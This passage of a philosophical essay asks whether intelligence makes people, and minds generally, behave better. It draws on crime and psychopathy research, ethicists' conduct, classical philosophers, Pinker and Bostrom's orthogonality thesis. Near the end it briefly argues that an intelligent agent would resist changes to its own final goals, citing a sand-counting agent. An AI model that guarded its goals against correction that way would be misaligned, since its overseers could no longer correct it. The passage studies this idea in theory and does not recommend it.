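Its interviews are more useful than its rates. One prisoner, a former management consultant, committed his first crime at 43, when he robbed a bank after losing his job. His intelligence didn't stop him, but it improved his planning, which included what he called a feasibility study to work out the likely return. The police caught him at his third bank, which he had already decided would be his last. His case fits Galloway and Pudney's explanation, since he turned to crime only after losing the career that gave him a reason not to.

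### Cheating and misconduct at work

Students who copy essays and employees who take credit for a colleague's work rarely end up in court. People with good prospects have little reason to steal a motorbike, but they can still cheat in these ways.

Intelligent students cheat and skip classes somewhat less than others on average, but a student who expects an A anyway has less to gain by copying. Other traits seem to have a stronger influence. *Personality, attitude, and demographic correlates of academic dishonesty* (2020), a meta-analysis, found that cheating had its largest reliable links with impulsivity, morality and a tendency to see bad behaviour as understandable. Intelligence may help students control their impulses, but it might also make them more likely to see cheating as understandable, because a clever student can think of better excuses, such as that everybody does it or that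 the exam was unfair.

The main evidence on conduct at work is *A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance* by Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh (2014). They looked at how intelligence relates to helpful behaviour outside people's job duties, such as volunteering time, and to harmful behaviour, such as theft, shirking and spreading rumours. Intelligence correlated at .23 with helpful behaviour, slightly more than it did with giving to charity among Swedish men. Its correlation with harmful behaviour was -.02, which is practically zero. Personality predicted harmful behaviour much better than intelligence.

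Once again, the result depended on who was reporting. Fradera (2014), in *There's a problem with assuming the most intelligent candidates make the best employees*, explains that when the researchers excluded self-reports and used only other people's ratings, more intelligent employees did appear to behave better. They may be better at hiding misconduct. A supervisor who is pleased with someone's work may also not notice that she leaves early, or may decide not to mind. Or less intelligent employees may underreport their own misconduct.

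Fradera also mentions a reason why the link between intelligence and crime might not show up at work. People who got into serious trouble when young may never get the jobs that researchers study, so the studies would miss many of the people whose conduct would have produced a correlation.

Intelligence could still restrain people who are inclined to misbehave. In *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability*, Harris combined conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability into one trait and found, in two studies, that it predicted misconduct most strongly among people of low ability. A bad-tempered but intelligent accountant may see that he would lose a client's account by shouting at the client. This finding resembles Ttofi's, that intelligence protects mainly those at high risk, but it is less certain. A later article on the same idea, *Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability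 on Counterproductive Work Behavior*, describes support for a general restraining effect as "mixed at best".

### The Nuremberg defendants

At the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War, the prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 of the surviving Nazi leaders. According to The Vintage News (2016), their average IQ was 128, which the test classed as "very superior", a level about 2% of people reach. Hjalmar Schacht, who had run the central bank, scored highest with 143. History Room (2021) lists scores of 141 for Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands, 138 for Hermann Göring and 128 for Albert Speer, the armaments minister. The lowest score was 106, for the newspaper publisher Julius Streicher.

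The exact scores may be somewhat inaccurate, because Gilbert gave a German adaptation of an American test to men who were awaiting trial and could be executed. But an error of ten points in either direction would hardly change the conclusion. Several men who could reason very well helped to organise aggressive war, slave labour and mass murder, so high intelligence does not rule out the gravest wrongdoing.

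The scores can't show how often high intelligence and serious wrongdoing occur together. To estimate that, we would need to know how many equally intelligent Germans refused to serve the regime, left the country or resisted, and nobody tested them. Senior officials in Britain or the United States might also have scored about as high, because becoming an admiral or running a central bank takes ability under any government. The tribunal also acquitted three of the 21 defendants, including Schacht.

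The trials do show that the evidence on crime depends heavily on people living under ordinary laws. If intelligent people avoid crime largely because a conviction would ruin their prospects, their restraint should weaken when the state rewards an act it used to punish. In Nazi Germany an ambitious official could win promotion by deporting people, and no German court at the time would have convicted him for it, so a study of criminal records would have counted him as law-abiding.

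### How often and how much

Intelligence can lower the number of harmful acts while increasing the damage one person can do. A drunk who starts a fight can injure only a few people before somebody stops him, but a dishonest fund manager can take the savings of thousands of people he never meets, and may continue for years if he keeps his accounts plausible. Intelligence helps people carry out long plans, win trust, get others to do the work and reach positions where a single decision affects many lives.

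The total harm a group does is the number of harmful acts multiplied by the average damage of each. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 people of average ability do something seriously dishonest, each causing $5,000 of damage, while only 2 out of every 100 highly able people do so, each causing $100,000. The able group has one-fifth as many wrongdoers but does four times as much harm, $200,000 compared with $50,000. These figures are invented, but the studies of crime described above could not detect such a pattern because none of them weighs offences by the damage they do. The Norwegian data also leave out some white-collar crime, pollution offences and breaches of workplace safety, because there were too few cases to analyse.

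However, power can matter more than intelligence. Famous Trials describes how Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had an IQ score of 138, ordered German submarine crews in September 1942 not to rescue survivors of the ships they sank. Intelligence probably helped Dönitz reach his post, but a man with an IQ of 100 in the same post could have given that order. Streicher's score was close to the national average, and he was able to do harm because he had a printing press and the government approved of what he printed.

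## Knowing what is right without being moved by it

Suppose the manager of a care home steals cash from the drawers of confused old residents. She would agree that this is wrong, and she could explain why as well as anyone, but she doesn't care. Philosophers call someone like her an amoralist, a person who sincerely judges that an act is wrong but has no motive to avoid it.

An amoralist has ordinary moral beliefs that make no difference to what she does. The accountant who steals to pay his gambling debts is not an amoralist, because he feels some pull not to. Nor is a thief who thinks it fair to rob the rich, because he has unusual beliefs about what is wrong. If amoralists are possible, someone could get much better at working out what is right without behaving any better.

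### Can there be an amoralist?

Motivational internalists think a sincere moral judgement always comes with some motive to act on it, though other motives may be stronger. Externalists think the motive comes from something separate, such as sympathy or a general wish to do right, which most people have but some could lack. In the 1980s the philosopher David Brink argued for externalism using the amoralist, a person who makes sincere moral judgements but has no motive to act on them. He argued that we seem able to imagine such a person without contradiction, so having a motive can't be part of what it means to judge that something is wrong. Hume's view that beliefs motivate people only when combined with a desire doesn't settle the matter, because some of his followers think a moral judgement is itself a kind of desire.

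Internalists reply that the manager doesn't really judge stealing to be wrong. R. M. Hare suggested in 1952 that people sometimes use moral words in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means only what other people call wrong. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who can use a machine to name colours reliably. Despite her accuracy, we might doubt that she fully understands the word "red".

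An externalist can deny that "wrong" is like "red", so Smith also argued from what happens when people change their minds. Suppose a decent woman plans to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the other. She will normally then want to vote for the other party. Internalists can say that the new motive came with the new judgement, while externalists have to say that she wanted all along to do whatever was right. Smith thought this gave a strange picture of good people, who would look after their children because it is right and not because they love them. Externalists answer that a good person can have both motives, and may need the general one when she lacks affection, for example when caring for a parent she never liked.

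Depression is a problem for the simplest form of internalism. A depressed man may still believe that he ought to visit his sister in hospital but feel no inclination to go. Smith therefore defended a weaker claim, that people who judge an act to be right will have some motive to do it unless they are being irrational. This version allows for an amoralist but implies that her reasoning is faulty. It also matters most to the question about intelligence, because if it is true, people who reason better should be more likely to act on their moral judgements.

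Philosophers usually argue about amoralists who are imaginary. Psychopathy offers a chance to look at real people who come close.

### The brilliant psychopath

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsive antisocial conduct. People have these traits to different degrees, so there is no sharp line between psychopaths and everyone else. The best-known measure is the Psychopathy Checklist, which the psychologist Robert Hare designed for use with prisoners. A trained rater interviews the prisoner, reads his records and scores him on each trait.

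In films and novels, psychopaths are often criminal masterminds like Hannibal Lecter. The idea that psychopaths are intelligent also has a medical source, *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), in which the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed "good intelligence" among their characteristics.

The evidence doesn't support him. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, pooled 105 correlations between intelligence and overall psychopathy and found an average of -.07. If two people were chosen at random, the more intelligent would be the more psychopathic about 48% of the time. The correlation differs between the traits that make up psychopathy. The last column of the table is calculated as if each trait followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true.

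| Traits | Correlation with intelligence | Expected percentile at IQ 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | -.07 | 44th |
| Interpersonal (charm, grandiosity, manipulation) | .14 | 61st |
| Affective (callousness, shallow emotion, no remorse) | -.16 | 37th |
| Impulsive and antisocial | -.09 | 43rd |

The interpersonal result is the only one that fits the stereotype, but it was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers analyzed verbal (-.03) and non-verbal (.05) tests separately. Raters may also find a man more charming if he speaks well. The result for callousness was more consistent, with negative correlations for both verbal (-.18) and non-verbal (-.12) tests.

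As with delinquency, low test scores might be a result of psychopathy and not a cause. Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*, partly avoided this problem by using data on 292 men from a working-class area of London, who took intelligence tests at age 8 and were rated for psychopathy at 48. Boys with lower scores tended to become slightly more callous, impulsive and antisocial men, but test scores had no clear relation to charm and manipulation.

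An earlier meta-analysis by Ernest O'Boyle and his colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients and found no relation between psychopathy and intelligence. This is evidence against the idea that the brilliant psychopaths are the ones who never go to prison. A 2018 version of the newer analysis, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, also found no relation among men, and a correlation of -.19 among women. It cites two studies of whether intelligence makes psychopathic people more dangerous. One found that the more intelligent committed more violence, and the other found no relation.

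Cleckley's patients, who were probably not typical, may have misled him. But high intelligence is still poor protection against callousness. With a correlation of -.16 between intelligence and callousness, about 37% of people with an IQ of 130 would be more callous than average.

### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

To be amoralists, psychopaths would have to make ordinary moral judgements but be indifferent to them. Psychologists initially doubted that psychopaths could make these judgements, because of a test originally designed for children. The test, which the philosopher Neil Levy describes in *Psychopaths and blame*, examines whether people can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Children as young as three can. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that pulling someone's hair would be wrong whatever the teacher said.

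In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a test of this kind to ten psychopathic inmates of British secure hospitals and ten other inmates. The psychopathic men mostly failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and they seldom mentioned the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong. Surprisingly, they treated breaches of convention as wrong even if someone in authority allowed them. They may have condemned every act because they hoped to be released.

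Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners in advance that half the acts were moral wrongs and half were not, so nobody could look good by condemning them all. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some narrower psychopathic traits helped predict it.

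Other researchers have used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. Flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five is an impersonal harm, and pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley is a personal one. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, with no significant difference between the groups. The psychopathic men also gave ordinary answers when asked how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. IQ scores were on file for seven of them and averaged 82.

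The title claims more than the study can support. The study included only 14 psychopathic men, too few for a good chance of detecting a difference from the men with no convictions unless it was very large, about 0.9 standard deviations. In four of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, the share of psychopathic men willing to do it was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than in the other groups. Moreover, the researchers asked the men "Would you do it?", which is about conduct as much as right and wrong.

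Asking people what they would do can give different results from asking what is acceptable. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues asked 102 students both questions about the same act (*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 2013). Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save others, but no more likely to call it acceptable. We would expect this pattern from mild amoralists, though these were students with somewhat higher scores, not criminals.

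*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples totalling 4,376 people and found a correlation of .14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. The correlation was .16 for dilemmas like the trolley case. It was .10, and could have been due to chance, for tests of moral reasoning in which people rank the considerations that matter in a case such as whether to steal a drug for a dying wife. The average correlation was .18 in published studies but only .03 in unpublished ones, so the true figure may be smaller than .14.

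Even these correlations may exaggerate how badly psychopathic people judge. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for five as the unusual answer, but many philosophers think it is the right one. A callous person and a committed utilitarian, who wants to do the most good overall, might both push the man off the footbridge, but only the utilitarian would do it for the sake of the five.

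The difference was clearer when researchers asked people which considerations matter to them. More psychopathic people gave less weight to whether someone gets hurt (-.26) and whether people are treated fairly (-.17). Dilemmas may not reveal this, because a person can solve them by applying a principle without imagining anyone's distress. Cardinale and Marsh make this argument in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015), where they found that psychopathy affected people's judgements about causing distress.

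Psychopathic people may also have some gap in their moral knowledge. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable and asked others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathic people differ a little from others both in their own judgments and in their sense of society's. So they probably understand most of what other people condemn, and differ more in how much it matters to them.

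### Nichols's argument against moral rationalism

Moral rationalists think that morality rests on reason, and that someone who sees what is right but is not moved by it must therefore be reasoning badly. In *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that psychopaths are evidence against two versions of this view.

According to the first version, the meaning of moral words guarantees that a rational person who judges an act wrong will have a motive to avoid it. If so, competent speakers should deny that a clear-headed psychopath really thinks hurting people is wrong. Nichols asked students about a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most said that he did understand it was wrong. Smith could reply that students with no training in philosophy may not notice everything their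 words imply. But the result makes it harder to present internalism as common sense.

The second version is a claim about psychology, that people make moral judgements by using their general ability to reason. Nichols's argument against it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If moral judgement comes from the ability to reason, people with defective moral judgement should also have some defect in their reasoning.
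2. Psychopaths have defective moral judgement, because they don't distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention.
3. Psychopaths have no relevant defect in their reasoning.
4. So moral judgement does not come from the ability to reason alone.

Nichols supported the third premise by pointing out that people who reason less well than adult psychopaths, including very young children, can still draw the distinction. Psychopaths do, however, lack a normal emotional response to suffering. Blair had found that their palms sweat less than other people's when they see pictures of someone in distress. Nichols concluded that moral judgement depends on emotion as well as on knowing the rules.

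Later evidence has weakened the second premise, which relied on Blair's small study. When Aharoni and colleagues removed the incentive to condemn everything, overall psychopathy no longer predicted mistakes. If psychopaths judge much as other people do, they provide no evidence that moral judgement needs normal emotions.

However, this defends rationalism only as an account of how people make moral judgements. Rationalists also have to explain why psychopaths act so badly when they can tell right from wrong. The better psychopaths' moral judgement turns out to be, the more they resemble amoralists, who know what is right but are not moved by it.

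### Do psychopaths reason badly about their own interests?

Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett defended rationalism by attacking the third premise. They argued that psychopaths reason badly in practical matters, including ones that affect only themselves. Psychopaths drop plans on a whim, take large risks for trivial rewards, and often fail to learn from punishment. Cleckley had already included poor judgement and the failure to follow any life plan in his list of features. If a man can't take his own future into account when he decides what to do, it is less surprising that he ignores other people's.

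In an experiment by the psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues, prisoners played a card game in which most of the early cards won money, but the odds got steadily worse until nearly every card lost. They could stop whenever they liked. The psychopathic prisoners kept playing much longer than the others and lost more.

Kennett also compared psychopaths with autistic people. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling but can be very conscientious about treating people fairly. She concluded that morality is centrally a concern to act on good reasons, which psychopaths lack. But people who have trouble reading feelings can still care about them. An autistic man who learns that he has upset his sister may be just as sorry as anyone else, so his conscience might still depend on emotion.

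Maibom and Kennett are right that normal intelligence doesn't guarantee good practical reasoning, as Stanovich also argues in his work on rationality. The near-zero correlation between psychopathy and intelligence therefore can't show that psychopaths reason well about what to do.

It is harder to show that bad practical reasoning explains their callousness. Many people gamble away their wages or abandon every plan they make and are still tender-hearted. The poor planning may also have an emotional cause, since someone who feels little fear has less reason to stop playing a losing game. In Newman's experiment, the psychopathic prisoners stopped about as early as the others when they had to wait five seconds after each card, so they could evidently see that they were losing once they were made to pause.

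The way psychologists measure psychopathy also makes the question harder to answer. The checklist includes points for impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals, so people with high scores tend to be bad planners by definition. A better test would look for people who are very callous but also patient and careful, like the con artist who waits three weeks before mentioning the investment. If they manage their own affairs well and judge right and wrong normally, the rationalist can't blame their indifference on generally bad reasoning. Studies that report only a total psychopathy score can't identify these people.

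### Do ethics professors behave better?

Professors of ethics spend their careers reasoning about right and wrong, and there is no reason to think that they lack normal feelings the way psychopaths do. If moral reasoning improves conduct, they should behave better than their colleagues.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a series of studies, many of which used records or direct observation:

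- Books on ethics of the kind that mostly professors and advanced students borrow were about 50% more likely to be missing from academic libraries than similar books on other areas of philosophy.
- At American philosophy conferences that relied on an honour system, 74% of the ethicists on the programme appeared to have paid the registration fee, compared with 76% of the other philosophers.
- Ethicists voted about as often as other professors, although political scientists voted more.
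- Audiences at conference sessions on ethics talked during the talks and slammed the door about as much as other audiences. Those at sessions on environmental ethics did leave less litter.

Each of these measures is open to doubt. Students may have taken the library books, and failing to pay a conference fee is a minor offence. But the measures have different weaknesses, and none of them shows ethicists behaving better overall.

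Schwitzgebel and Rust also surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. Ethicists set higher standards on some issues. For example, 60% of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of the eight issues in the survey.

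Schwitzgebel and Rust also used the survey to test how well professors knew their own conduct. More than 80% of each group said that it was bad not to answer students' emails consistently, and most claimed to answer nearly all of them. The researchers then sent them messages that appeared to come from students. Ethicists replied about as often as other professors, and professors who thought it was wrong to ignore emails were no more likely to reply. Professors' estimates of their own reply rates were poor predictors of whether they replied.

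Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner's later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries found much the same, except that ethicists held stricter views on eating meat and also reported eating less of it.

Schwitzgebel's explanation is that most people try to be about as good as the people around them, rather than good by some absolute standard. An ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may still order the lamb because her colleagues all do. Alternatively, ethics may attract people who find it hard to behave well, in which case studying it could have improved them without the comparison showing it. Most ethicists also work on abstract questions, and years spent on the meaning of "ought" may not improve everyday behavior such as answering email.

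### An ethics class that changed what students ate

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and the philosopher Peter Singer tested whether studying ethics changes behaviour by comparing two groups of students, 1,332 in all, from four large philosophy classes. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the other read one on giving to charity. Each group could also watch a video on its topic, and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant.

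Afterwards, 43% of the students in the meat group agreed that it was unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% in the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate. Before the class, 52% of purchases in both groups of at least $4.99 included meat. After it, the share fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

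Schwitzgebel had expected no effect. The change was modest: meat purchases fell by roughly a seventh, and the receipts covered only what students bought on campus. But the students changed what they bought when they had no reason to think anyone was checking.

The findings about the professors and the students are less inconsistent than they look. The professors had known the arguments for years and settled into their habits, while many of the students may have been thinking about the subject for the first time. The subject was also an easy case for moral teaching, because students could act on the conclusion by ordering a different lunch.

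The experiment can't show whether the argument itself changed what the students ate. The video may have upset them, or they may have wanted to please a teaching assistant they liked. Even if the argument did change what they ate, externalists can say it worked because most people already dislike the thought of animals suffering, and so learn from an article about factory farms that something they care about is at stake. The care-home manager might learn just as much about farming from the same article without changing what she eats.

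## Whether better reasoning leads to better goals

The students who bought less meat after their ethics class may only have learned how to act on a concern they already had. Several philosophers go further and claim that reasoning well gives people better ultimate goals, meaning the things they want for their own sake. If they are right, the care-home manager who stole hasn't thought hard enough, and a sufficiently intelligent person in her place would give the money back.

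### Does anyone do wrong knowingly?

The oldest version of this claim, which philosophers call moral intellectualism, is that people do wrong only out of ignorance. Socrates defends it in Plato's *Protagoras*. Most people, he says, treat knowledge like a slave that fear, love or pleasure can drag about. A man knows he shouldn't have another drink, but pleasure overcomes him and he has one. Socrates thinks this description makes no sense, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

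1. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and pain the only thing bad in itself.
2. People always choose what they believe will bring them the best balance of pleasure over pain.
3. So someone who chooses a worse balance has measured wrongly, which is a kind of ignorance.
4. To act wrongly is to choose a worse balance.
5. So people act wrongly only out of ignorance.

Socrates supports the claim about pleasure by pointing out that people call drunkenness bad because it leads to disease and poverty, and call surgery good, although it hurts, because it leads to health. The drinker must therefore have accepted a large pain later in exchange for a small pleasure now. Socrates compares this to eyesight, in which near things look bigger than distant ones, and says that a skill in measuring would correct the mistake.

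Many people would deny that pleasure is the only good, since they also care about things like keeping a promise to someone who has died. On Wilburn's (2016) reading, Plato attributes this premise to Protagoras and to ordinary people, so it may not be Plato's own view. But the argument doesn't need the premise, because it seems odd that people would knowingly take less of whatever they value.

The second premise rules out weakness of will, acting against one's own better judgement. Socrates could reply that the drinker's judgement changes when the glass is in front of him and changes back the next morning. The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives him some support, because players with lower test scores often gave up a larger reward later to get 2 points immediately. But in the goal-neglect experiment, people broke a rule that they could state when asked, which doesn't look like ignorance. Aristotle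 thought people also differ in strength of will, and in a passage quoted in *Weakness of the Will*, he describes self-controlled people as mastering temptations that defeat most others.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because the pleasure and pain are the agent's own. If nobody ever catches the care-home manager, she may have measured her own pleasure and pain correctly. Socrates gets his listeners to agree that actions aimed at a pleasant and painless life are honourable, but nobody asks whose life he means. In other dialogues he argues that injustice damages the wrongdoer's own soul, but a thief who feels no guilt would need to be persuaded of this. Without that claim, the argument shows at most that knowledge makes people prudent.

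Aristotle thought Socrates was partly right. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is mere smartness if the goal is bad. A clever villain can reason correctly and get what he planned. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character, because character sets the goal. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

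Aristotle's "cleverness" is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence, but Aristotle doesn't think goals are a matter of taste. He says wickedness deceives people about what is worth aiming at. The manager is therefore making a mistake, but calculating more carefully won't correct it, because all her calculations start from it.

Aristotle also saw that people who are naturally kind or brave can do harm if they lack reason, like a strong man who can't see and falls harder because of his strength. For example, a grandmother who means well may poison a baby by giving him honey because he likes it.

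### Singer's escalator

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, compares reasoning to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. He repeats a story in which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes found a copy of Euclid's geometry open at a theorem and swore it was impossible. Hobbes read the proof, which sent him back to an earlier theorem, then a still earlier one, until he had to accept the result. Similarly, the people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks had no idea that counting would lead to square roots.

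Singer thinks that ethics developed in a similar way. Suppose a woman in an early tribe says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers. The others will ask her what the difference is, and "it benefits me" won't satisfy them. A warrior who claims extra nuts for his skill in fighting has a better answer, but it commits him to giving as much to anyone who fights as well, and to taking less himself when he grows old. Singer's argument can be set out like this:

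1. People who live in a group have to justify their conduct to one another.
2. A justification that the whole group can accept has to be impartial, at least in form.
3. People who reason impartially within their group will eventually find no good reason to stop at its borders.
4. So reasoning tends, over generations, to lead people to give equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

Powerful people can often avoid justifying themselves. A slave owner didn't have to persuade his slaves of anything. Singer could answer that slave owners had to defend slavery to other free people, some of whom were not convinced. Even so, his argument works best when the people affected can argue back or make trouble.

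A rule can also be impartial in form and still suit the person who proposes it. Singer admits that the warrior might have argued for the gatherers if he had been a gatherer. He replies that even the pretence of impartiality gives reasoning some influence, because the warrior now has to abide by his rule. The research on myside bias suggests that this influence is small, since more able people still gave more arguments for their own side than for the other.

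The step from concern for one's own group to concern for outsiders is the most doubtful. The rule "Everyone should put their own country first" applies to every country equally, yet people who follow it still favor their compatriots over foreigners. Singer considers a more extreme rule, that everyone should pursue only their own interests. He accepts that it isn't self-contradictory and that someone could hold it and be unmoved by any objection. But he replies that no group of rational beings has a reason to adopt a rule that could be disastrous for all of them. This reply works well against universal selfishness but less well against patriotism, which may suit a country's citizens well.

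Singer also says he is asking how a group might choose its morality, which is a separate question from what is rational for an individual. His argument is therefore about the standards people defend in public. A clever member of the tribe could help write good rules about nuts and still steal some in secret.

### Rising test scores and falling violence

The psychologist Steven Pinker applies a similar argument to history. In *Decline of Violence* (2011), he argues that if I tell you it is bad for you to hurt me, I commit myself to saying that it is bad for me to hurt you, because swapping "me" and "you" makes no logical difference. He accepts that reasoning can serve persecution as well as tolerance, but thinks it favours peace when people care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and can follow their reasoning. However, people can also protect themselves without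 appealing to a principle, as when a farmer warns that his brothers will burn down the barn of anyone who hits him.

Pinker's historical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Violence has declined over the long run.
2. People have become better at abstract reasoning.
3. Better reasoning helped to cause the decline.
4. So, other things being equal, a smarter world is a less violent one.

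As evidence that violence has declined, Pinker cites estimates that about 15% of people in societies without a state died violently, five times the share in the twentieth century. He adds that European homicide rates have fallen at least thirtyfold since the Middle Ages. Epstein, in *Book Review*, objects that more than 175 million people died in war-related violence in the twentieth century. Both can be right, because Pinker measures deaths as a share of the population.

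Pinker bases his claim that reasoning has improved on the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores that the philosopher James Flynn noticed in the early 1980s. An average teenager today would have scored 130 by the standards of 1910, and a typical person from 1910 would score 70 by today's. Pinker says the gain is mostly on abstract questions, such as what a pound and an inch have in common, and not in general intelligence. A reviewer in Commonweal doubted that rising scores are strong evidence of rising rationality. Stanovich's work supports this doubt, since people can do well on IQ tests without reasoning well in daily life.

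The timing is a problem for the causal premise. Most of the fall in European homicide, the end of witch trials and the end of slavery in the Americas all came before the rise in test scores. Scores kept rising through the decades of both world wars and between 1960 and 1980, when the American murder rate roughly doubled.

The effect would also be too small. If a 30-point gain over time had the same effect as the difference between Swedish men with IQs of 70 and 100, violent crime would fall to somewhere between a half and a little under a third of its old level. That would be a large fall, but far less than thirtyfold. Even this estimate is too high, because the Flynn effect is not a gain in general intelligence.

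Pinker can reply that literacy, cities and travel were improving people's reasoning long before anyone measured it. That may be true, but there are no IQ scores from 1600 to support it.

Other causes could explain much of the decline. According to The New Atlantis' *Swords into Syllogisms*, Pinker's longer book, *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, attributes the change to outside forces acting on an unchanged human nature, including strong governments and trade as well as reason. When a king's courts start to hang men for revenge killings, there will be fewer such killings even if people want revenge as much as ever. The National Interest's *Pinker the Prophet* adds that countries could be peaceful at home and still fight wars, so the various declines may not have one cause.

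Even where reasoning did reduce violence, it may not have changed anyone's final goals. Villagers who stop believing in witchcraft will stop burning witches, but they still have the same goal of protecting their children and cattle. Hume described this kind of change, in which reason corrects a desire that rests on a false belief. Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* makes the stronger claim that practice in abstract grouping, such as classing dogs and rabbits together as mammals, has also improved how people reason about outsiders. That may be true, but people can recognize outsiders as fellow humans without caring about them. Slave traders, for example, chained their captives because they knew that human beings would plan an escape.

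The answer also depends on what "better" means. Smith, reviewing Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, accuses him of judging the past by present standards. Calling today's goals an improvement requires choosing a moral standard, which counting murders does not.

### If there are moral facts

Moral realists think such a standard exists, and that it doesn't depend on what anyone wants or believes. Some of them use it to argue against the orthogonality thesis:

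1. There are moral facts.
2. A mind intelligent enough to discover mathematics would discover them too.
3. Anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has a motive to avoid it.
4. In a sufficiently intelligent mind, that motive would outweigh any others.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent mind would act rightly.

Many philosophers reject the first premise. Singer quotes J. L. Mackie's remark that objective values would be "entities of a very strange sort". They would exist independently of our desires and yet give us reasons to act. Realists can answer that numbers are strange too, and most people still think there are facts about them. But a fact about prime numbers doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to act.

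The comparison with mathematics also makes moral discovery look easier than it may be. A false assumption in mathematics may eventually lead to a contradiction, but a cruel moral code can be consistent. Bostrom adds that an agent could reason perfectly about how to achieve its goals and still lack another faculty it needs to understand moral facts. Realists may reply that it would be odd for a mind that had mastered physics, law and history to fail to understand moral facts.

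Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays shows what such a gap could look like. He makes no factual mistake, since he knows that the pain will be as bad as on any other day, that he will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with his case whether or not Parfit is right that the preference is irrational. If Parfit is right, a brilliant planner can be irrational in this way, and if he is wrong, the man has no error to correct.

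More intelligence might even make his situation worse. On Tuesdays he minds pain as much as anyone, so once the drilling starts he will want the dentist to stop. If he is clever, he will foresee this on Monday and choose a dentist who will keep drilling even if he protests.

This answer can seem true only by definition, since Bostrom's definition of intelligence excludes the ability to recognise what is worth wanting. He replies that he wants to predict what agents will do, and that skill at planning is enough to make an agent powerful whether or not we call it rational.

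Externalists deny that understanding a moral fact always brings a motive. Bostrom doesn't need to take their side, because he can grant that full understanding would motivate anyone and answer that an intelligent agent might not have it. If understanding that theft is wrong takes only the ability to explain why, the care-home manager understands it and still isn't moved. If it takes something more, the realist has to show that intelligence provides it.

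Bostrom answers the claim that the moral motive would win by saying that another desire might override it, like the accountant's desperation to pay his gambling debts or an addict's craving for heroin. A realist might reply that a great increase in intelligence would also change the craving. That is possible, and Bostrom assumes rather than proves that an overriding desire could accompany any level of intelligence. But intelligent addicts who recover often do so because they also want to keep their children or their health. The realist would have to explain how intelligence could overcome the craving in someone who wanted nothing else as much.

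### Examining one's own goals

Some people who doubt that there are moral facts still expect intelligent minds to improve their goals by thinking about them. Their argument can be put this way:

1. An intelligent mind can examine its own final goals.
2. When it does, it will find that some of them are arbitrary.
3. A mind that sees that a goal is arbitrary will drop it.
4. So intelligent minds will tend to end up with better goals.

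The ability to examine a goal does not give an agent a reason to risk losing it. An agent that wants only to count grains of sand would predict that it would count fewer if its goal changed, which on Bostrom's account gives it a reason to avoid the change.

He also describes exceptions, such as an agent that might want to become more compassionate or decide to value keeping its promises for its own sake so that others will trust it. People often let their goals drift, so the argument is more plausible for them than for the sand-counter. But a person who sets out to become more compassionate already has a goal that favours compassion.

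Calling a goal arbitrary requires a standard. If "arbitrary" means that nothing further justifies the goal, every final goal is arbitrary, including the wish for one's friends to be happy. If it means that the goal treats similar things differently, someone has to decide which differences matter. Realists can say that moral facts determine which ones matter, but then the argument from reflection depends on the argument from moral facts.

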